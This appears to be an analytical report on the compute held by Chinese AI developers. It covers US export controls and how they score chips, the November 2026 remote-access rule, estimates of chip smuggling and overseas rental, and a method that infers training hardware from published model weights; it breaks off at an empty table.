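Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia. They would add about 80,000 H100e to DeepSeek's fleet, four times the leaked total. Huawei was expected to make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, so filling the order could take more than a year. According to the same report, DeepSeek planned to use the chips for inference and still trained its models on Nvidia hardware.

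### Other Chinese developers

ByteDance probably has the most compute of any Chinese developer. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, more than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu or Huawei. The method used for OpenAI does not work for ByteDance because this figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. That method would give ByteDance over 4 million H100e, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's latest figures imply for all the chips in China.

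The known parts of ByteDance's AI fleet are much smaller. A ByteDance subsidiary rents 2,304 Nvidia B200s in Norway, according to a loan agreement published with a stock market filing by the British cloud company Nscale (Tom's Hardware, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). ByteDance also reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from the Shanghai company Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*).

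The best clue to Tencent's compute is a leaked plan to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, reported in The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, which cites a person familiar with the company. At the 2025 rental prices above, that would rent 300,000 to 400,000 H100e for a year, though rents have since risen and Tencent would have spent some of the money buying chips. After new US restrictions in November 2026, Tencent was considering moving up to half of the budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba's planned overseas spending on Nvidia hardware was larger than Tencent's. Alibaba said in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips*, but it did not say how many.

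Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The company expected that losing this access would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Neither this account nor Moonshot's models show how many chips it has. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

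Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, disclosed its spending on research compute as it prepared to go public, according to Epoch AI. That figure doesn't show how many chips the company has. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that Zhipu has also completed a data center for Chinese-made chips.

The largest Chinese training cluster with a disclosed chip count belongs to Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. In June 2026, Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham's figures for the amount of computation and the training time imply 0.3 to 0.6 H100e per chip, which would give the cluster about as much computing power as DeepSeek's entire fleet.

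| Developer | Figure | H100e | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Whole fleet, July 2026 | about 20,000 | Leak |
| DeepSeek | 16,000 Ascend 950s allocated | about 8,000 | Leak |
| DeepSeek | 160,000 Ascend 950DTs planned | about 80,000 | Leak |
| ByteDance | A fifth of China's data center capacity | unknown | Estimate |
| ByteDance | 2,304 B200s rented in Norway | about 5,300 | Disclosure by the supplier |
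| ByteDance | 50,000 Iluvatar chips planned | unknown | Leak |
| Tencent | Nvidia budget for 2027 | 300,000–400,000 if all rented | Leak; conversion is an estimate |
| Alibaba | Next Qwen model trained on its own chips | unknown | Disclosure |
| Moonshot | Training compute rented, mostly abroad | unknown | Leak |
| Zhipu | Spending on research compute | unknown | Disclosure |
| Meituan | 50,000 domestic chips in one cluster | 15,000–30,000 | Disclosure; conversion is an estimate |

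### How concentrated is compute in each country?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used compute equal to about 11 percent of what US companies owned, and the five leading US developers together used about 39 percent. DeepSeek's total compute, according to a leaked figure, is less than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for China.

Liang blames part of China's disadvantage on this fragmentation. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, an unconfirmed translation, he says that the United States has perhaps three companies building foundation models while China has far too many, so its resources are "spread thin". He expects three or four serious competitors to remain in China. Liang was asking investors to back one of them, so he had a reason to favor consolidation. But his description fits Meituan, a delivery company that used tens of thousands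 of scarce chips to train its own model.

China's variety of chips makes the problem worse. Cunningham points out that processors from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese makers use different software, networks and number formats, so a developer cannot easily combine them to train one model. The chips can still run separate jobs, such as inference and small experiments.

However, China's compute could be highly concentrated in a few internet companies, even though DeepSeek, its best-known AI startup, has very little. Tencent's Nvidia budget for 2027 alone would have been enough to rent more than ten times DeepSeek's leaked fleet, and ByteDance and Alibaba may have more compute than Tencent. These companies do not use all of it for their own models. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* notes that Chinese startups can rent from Alibaba's and ByteDance's clouds, much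 as OpenAI rented from Microsoft.

There is not enough evidence to fully rank the Chinese developers by compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent almost certainly each have more than DeepSeek. ByteDance probably has the most, but it is unclear whether Alibaba or Tencent has more. Without fleet sizes for Moonshot and Zhipu, neither can be compared with DeepSeek.

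## Which export controls limit China's compute, and how do they count precision?

US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. Since November 19, 2026, they have also restricted Chinese companies' use of such chips in data centers abroad. The most powerful chip Nvidia may sell to China is the H200, and only with a license. The US government approved large numbers of H200s in 2026, but Beijing let few of them into the mainland, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

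The rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the bits in each operation. The number format matters most for Nvidia's B300 and GB300, because they have extra speed in FP4.

### The first limits and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first limits on AI chips in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a license if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits per operation, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 only just met both thresholds. Its peak 8-bit speed is 624 trillion operations per second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

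Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without a license because their slower connections, at 400 gigabytes per second, did not meet the rule's second condition.

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule dropped the connection speed test, so any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license. It also restricted many chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without a density limit, a buyer could have assembled the same compute from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

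The H20 fits just inside these limits. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, slightly under 2,400. Its chip area is 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with its TPP. The rule set no limit on memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 high memory bandwidth.

### How TPP treats 16, 8 and 4 bits

The regulation defines TPP as follows:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (trillions per second) × bit length

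A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Chipmakers count it as two operations, so the product of the first two terms is the speed in teraFLOP/s on a chip's specification sheet. For the H100, TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8 and 989 × 16 = 15,824 in BF16. The two figures differ only because of rounding.

The two results match because the H100's speed doubles when the number of bits halves, so the product of the two stays the same. The rules include the bit length for this reason. If they counted operations alone, the H100 would seem twice as powerful in FP8 as in BF16, and regulators would need a separate limit for each format.

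TPP rises when halving the bits more than doubles a chip's speed. Each chip in a GB300 system does about 5,000 teraFLOP/s in FP8 and 15,000 in FP4, so its TPP rises by half, from 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 to 15,000 × 4 = 60,000.

When a chip's score differs between number formats, the regulation uses the highest, so the GB300's legal score is 60,000. Like the H100-equivalent, the regulation uses the speed for ordinary "dense" calculations. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a law firm article in the National Law Review, lists the standalone B300 at 54,000, also its FP4 value (13,500 × 4).

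A chip's score therefore depends on its best format, whatever format the customer uses. A developer who trains only in FP8 gets two thirds of the GB300's rated performance. H100-equivalents, which use 8-bit speed, have the opposite bias.

### Limits on memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Until then, Chinese chip designers such as Huawei could buy memory stacks from foreign suppliers and place them beside their own processors. The control applies to stacks sold separately, so it did not stop sales of Nvidia's H20, a finished processor that includes the memory. A shortage of separate stacks now limits how many AI chips China can make.

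The H20 lost its exemption in April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China. The government based the requirement on the chip's memory and connection speeds, which TPP does not measure. The requirement cut off China's largest legal source of foreign AI chips. The US agreed that summer to grant licenses, but by then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and sales did not recover.

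### The H200: approved, but mostly undelivered

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200's TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Its memory is also faster than the H20's.

The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licenses for such chips. It now reviews applications individually if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, also qualifies, but Blackwell chips, at 36,000 or more, do not.

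Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions attached to the licenses. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers or use production capacity that those customers needed. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country on the way to China. Buyers also had to screen their own customers.

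The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to license data that a congressional committee released in November (Khaleej Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US*, 2026). But deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

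Beijing was now the main obstacle. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology and approves H200 imports case by case. The first approved chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US license covered up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* (Tom's Hardware) reported that many of these chips were meant for Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

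Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds three figures:

- Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25.
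- Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.
- About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

The first two figures are consistent. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, and ten companies with 10,000 each would have 100,000. The third is harder to explain, because 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion at the same price. That is far more than Nvidia's reported sales to China that quarter, and in August the company had said its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero. Nvidia may not have recorded most of those chips as sales to China, or the figure may be too high. If the 600,000 figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong amount to a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for everything Chinese companies held.

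In early December 2026, the H200 was therefore still legal to export with a license, but Nvidia was not shipping it and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. A change of policy in Beijing could quickly release the chips in Hong Kong but would not by itself make Nvidia resume shipments.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The 2023 rule also required a license for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license to buy Blackwell chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company because BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. ChinaTalk estimated in April that Chinese developers had obtained about a million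 H100e this way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts such rentals. BIS announced the rule on November 15 and filed it for public inspection on November 16, so press accounts date it anywhere from November 15 to 17. It took effect when the government published it on November 19, but it is an interim final rule, so BIS is still accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

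The company that sells or ships the chips, not the Chinese customer, needs the license. It needs one if it knows the chips are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP scores. The data center's owner or operator needs a license if it later starts renting out that much to such companies, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

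Location makes little difference as long as the data center is outside the United States. A facility in Norway counts the same as one in Malaysia, and US cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign data centers. But the new control covers only exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to compute that a Chinese company rents from a data center inside the United States, as the National Law Review article points out.

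BIS also tried to prevent some ways around the threshold. Separate sites count as one if they share work over a network. A non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company counts as Chinese. If a data center refuses to show how it screens its customers, BIS will presume the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

Compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, is exempt if the supplier reports it to BIS. This could help ByteDance run TikTok's feed from foreign data centers. The exemption would not cover a group of chips also used to train language models, because it excludes any system that generates new content. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that, under the rule's introduction, data centers serving recommender systems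 can continue for 90 days but then need a license.

Other data centers that already rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies also have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they risk losing access to new chips. BIS will decide each application individually and has not published a quota. The amount of rented compute China loses therefore depends largely on how many licenses BIS grants.

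A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of smuggling through these countries unusually high. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Oracle can receive chips in Malaysia under this exemption, but it would need a license to rent ByteDance chips totaling more than 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, but the rule's summary names only the five countries above.

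The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, by reducing the ways a manufacturer can show that a chip falls outside the controls.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says the rule always required a license if a Chinese company remotely used more than 50 percent of a data center's compute, and it has asked companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable".

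BIS's legal authority over cloud access is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it this authority. Congress has not passed the bill, and BIS's support for it could help a company argue in court that the agency lacked the authority.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

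Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP gives the number of those chips that a data center can rent to Chinese companies without a license. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed this threshold.

| Chip | Peak speed used (teraFLOP/s) | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 in FP8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 in FP8 or 9,000 in FP4 | 36,000 | 334 |
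| B300 | 13,500 in FP4 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300, if FP8 counted | 5,000 in FP8 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300, as the rule counts it | 15,000 in FP4 | 60,000 | 201 |

Counting the GB300 in FP4 lowers its limit from 300 chips to 200. For a customer who trains in FP8, 200 GB300s supply about 506 H100e, a third less than the 757 H100s that the same threshold allows. For a customer who can use FP4, the GB300s would provide about 3,000 petaFLOP/s, twice what the H100s can do in FP8, their fastest floating-point format.

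The exact rating can determine whether a company ordering whole racks of 72 chips needs a license. National Law Review's article puts a GB300 rack at 3.9 million TPP, using the standalone B300's rating, so three racks total 11.7 million and stay under the threshold. At 60,000 TPP per chip, three racks total almost 13 million and need a license. The regulation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so the second calculation is probably right.

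The threshold is low by either count. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has formally rescinded, would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. The 757 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts at the power use assumed earlier for OpenAI's chips. In its 2025 guidance, BIS asked exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts.

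The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary rents in Norway total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold. Training a leading model takes far more chips. Cunningham's estimate for training Kimi K3 was about five days on 50,000 GB300s. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the same run would take nearly three and a half years on 200 GB300s. A developer could still rent small groups of chips at many unconnected sites to serve customers, but could not easily combine them to train one large model, because connected sites would count as one site.

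### The case for the controls and Nvidia's case against them

BIS defends the controls by arguing that compute used for commercial AI can also train models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is hard to permit one use and block the other. The approved H200 buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Reuters found that one buyer of H200s in October was a blacklisted university, which US companies may not supply without a license and which has close links to China's armed forces.

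Many supporters of the controls also want to preserve the US lead in AI, and Chinese executives' reactions suggest that the controls slow their companies down. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that computing power was China's largest disadvantage.

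Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that keeping US chipmakers out of China would mainly help their Chinese competitors. In April 2026 he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department had made a similar argument in January, defending H200 sales as good for the American technology industry.

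Much of this disagreement is about what a Chinese company does when the controls stop it from buying an Nvidia chip. If it buys a Huawei chip instead, the controls reduce China's compute only a little and give Huawei a customer. If Huawei has already sold all the chips it can make, the company has to do without or get Nvidia chips some other way. The second case seems more accurate for 2026, when Huawei was reportedly rationing its chips among customers. So in the short run, each H200 kept out of China probably reduces the country's compute.

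Huang's argument is stronger over the long term. Customers who have no alternative give Huawei revenue and a reason to improve its software. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support him, since it imposed them while Chinese companies were short of compute, presumably because it expected Nvidia's chips to take sales from domestic ones. But the same restrictions weaken his case for loosening US controls, because US licenses alone cannot keep Nvidia in the Chinese market if Beijing keeps its chips out.

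Nvidia has recently made concessions to its critics. Huang resigned in November after revelations about his relationship with the head of a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating for possible chip smuggling, and he returned 11 days later. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use technology that tracks the location of its chips. It also signaled openness to government limits on exports to US adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia probably did this more because of political pressure than because it changed its mind about China.

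Congress may soon make the controls harder to loosen. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced processors, and the Match Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, so the doubts about BIS's authority over rented compute would remain.

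## How much compute do Chinese developers get through smuggling and overseas rental?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought 450,000 to 660,000 H100e of AI chips into China, and Chinese companies were probably renting another 670,000 to 1 million H100e overseas. These are central estimates, and the true figures could easily be half or twice as large. Together, the two channels supplied roughly as much compute as the about 1.4 million H100e that China had bought officially or produced itself. Smuggling violates US export controls, while renting was generally legal until the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026.

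### Three estimates of smuggling

Nobody publishes sales figures for smuggled chips, so analysts work from court cases and reporters' interviews with sellers. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first major estimate, which covered 2024. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

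The range is so wide because reporters found sellers of very different sizes. Epoch AI, which reuses the CNAS inputs, allows for 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips, but a few very large sellers could multiply that total.

ChinaTalk estimated 312,000 H100e for 2025 by adapting the CNAS simulation to include faster chips, the US restriction on the H20 and newly reported cases. It then added 140,000 H100e for 2024, for a total of 452,000, but it counted every chip smuggled in 2024 as an H100. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, so a better conversion for 2024 is 103,000 H100e, which lowers the total to about 415,000.

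The table below compares these estimates with Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Epoch AI | both years | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |

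For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that 30 percent more chips were smuggled than ChinaTalk does, and that the chips were faster. It thinks about half were Blackwells, because the Financial Times found that the Blackwell B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip and US prosecutors described B200 shipments in the Supermicro case. In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz attributes an estimate of two million smuggled chips to Epoch AI, but that is more than four times Epoch AI's published median.

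Epoch AI combines two calculations. One follows the CNAS method and gives about 700,000 H100e. The other starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to their official buyers. With middle values for each input, it goes roughly like this:

1. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, make up nine tenths of that.
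2. Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro chips, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoints leaves about 190,000 H100e.
3. Epoch AI assumes that about 80 percent of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
4. It assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 600,000 H100e.

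The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The last step, which assumes that a quarter of smuggling is detected, affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI chose a quarter partly because investigators detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. The same arithmetic gives 1.5 million H100e at 10 percent and 190,000 at 80 percent.

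The estimates are therefore too high if the big cases account for most of the smuggling or if many of the allegations are false, and too low if other schemes as large as the Supermicro one have gone unreported. The three estimates broadly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on the CNAS work.

Customs records offer a more independent check. In a September 2026 study, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese importers have little reason to hide servers with export-controlled chips from their own customs service, because selling those chips is legal in China. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 140,000 to 210,000 H100e, or a fifth to a third of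 its median estimate. The true number would be lower if some of the servers were ordinary ones, or if the two countries record the same trade differently. The method also misses chips that reached China from other countries or under false descriptions.

Investigators can trace only a tiny part of this trade to individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. That is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian data. Either most smuggling is missing from the records C4ADS used, or the large estimates are wrong. The Supermicro indictment supports the first explanation, since it alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone.

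### Megaspeed

Megaspeed buys Nvidia chips and rents them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. Its customers include Alibaba, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China*. It is also suspected of sending chips to China.

The main public evidence is a gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and the equipment Nvidia found. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the company's equipment and found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the other 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100e. They could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. ABP Live reports that Nvidia's own inquiry found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies breaking any rules.

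The US government has confirmed that it is investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. The Commerce Department opened its case in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement of November 16, 2026, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Neither department has disclosed any charges.

On November 23, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, as The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Any US export to them now requires a license, which will probably be denied. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that a listing does not prove a crime. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba calls the subsidiary's listing a mistake and says it never diverted controlled chips.

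Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's chip purchases because it does not cover goods made outside the United States. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

Malaysia's trade ministry is also investigating whether any chips from Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary left the country. Companies have needed a permit to export advanced US AI chips from Malaysia since July 2025, and the ministry says it never gave the subsidiary one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

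In the simplified calculation above, clearing Megaspeed completely would lower the smuggling estimate from about 600,000 to about 435,000 H100e, while proof that all 50,000 chips went to China would raise it to about 790,000.

### Rented chips

Renting was legal for most of this period, so some contracts are public. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 34,000 H100e) through a Japanese cloud company. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

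One of the largest reported projects is ByteDance's in Malaysia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company planned to use about 36,000 B200s, worth more than $2.5 billion, through a provider called Aolani Cloud. Those chips would equal about 82,000 H100e, four times the leaked figure for DeepSeek's whole fleet and more than 100 times the threshold in the new remote-access rule. But in March 2026 this was still a plan. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) notes that Aolani told the Journal it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4 percent of the planned value.

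ChinaTalk built its national estimate by assigning a range to each reported rental cluster and adding them up. The largest and least certain is one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk then scaled up the total to allow for unreported rentals. Its median estimate is about 1 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk also asked the four major US cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

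King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower one, 670,000 H100e, counts the rentals that journalists and other researchers have reported. For the upper one, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and removed chips that Chinese customers could not have been renting:

- Taking out sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves about 16 million.
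- Taking out the cloud compute that leading US developers use leaves about 11 million.
- Sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers brings the total down to about 9 million.

The 9 million figure includes everything that anyone could have rented, so it is an upper limit, not a realistic estimate. If Chinese companies had rented all of it, they would have used more compute than the five leading US developers combined. King thinks the real number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

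Malaysia's chip imports also point toward the lower end. Fernholz cites an Epoch AI estimate that the country imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. These would supply 275,000 H100e if they were all H100s or H200s, and about 700,000 if they all came from GB200 systems. Even if they all came from GB200 systems and served Chinese customers, ChinaTalk's median would require more than 300,000 H100e elsewhere. That is possible, since Chinese companies also rent in Japan, Europe and the United States, but ChinaTalk's figure may include some clusters that were still under construction.

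These estimates are too high if they count planned chips as installed, or if Chinese customers share the clusters with others. They are too low if small cloud companies rent out a lot of unreported compute. ChinaTalk considers these companies the least understood part of the market and says it has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching them.

Chinese developers can use rented chips for training as well as for serving customers. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The delay in sending data between China and a distant data center, which made ChinaTalk doubt that rented chips could be used for training, matters little because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center.

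### Hardware traces in Chinese models

US officials and journalists have accused two Chinese developers of using Blackwell chips. In December 2025, the news site The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwells smuggled into China (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)). Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia (The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*).

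In July 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training (Kasanmascheff, *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*).

None of the accusers published technical evidence. The first came on November 12, 2026, from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group called Unemployment Labs. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* shows that a model's published weights can reveal which kind of chip created them. The method works as follows:

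1. Before training starts, software fills the model with random-looking starting weights. A generator produces them from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequences.
2. The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units it has. Hopper chips have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the chips in GB200 and GB300 systems have 152.
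3. The number of workers determines where each random value ends up. In DePue's simplified example, the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If there are only 40 workers, the same values go to positions 1, 41 and 81.
4. Training changes most of the weights but leaves a few as they were. For example, a model may reserve weights for symbols that never appear in its training text.
5. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for those that reproduce the surviving values. He then tested each match on weights that he had kept out of the search.

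With so many combinations, some will match by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest matches ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

He also repeated the process on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an H100 reproduced none. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values for the older DeepSeek-V3, while the B300 failed. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

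| Model | Developer | Released | Matching chips | Blackwells needed for training | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
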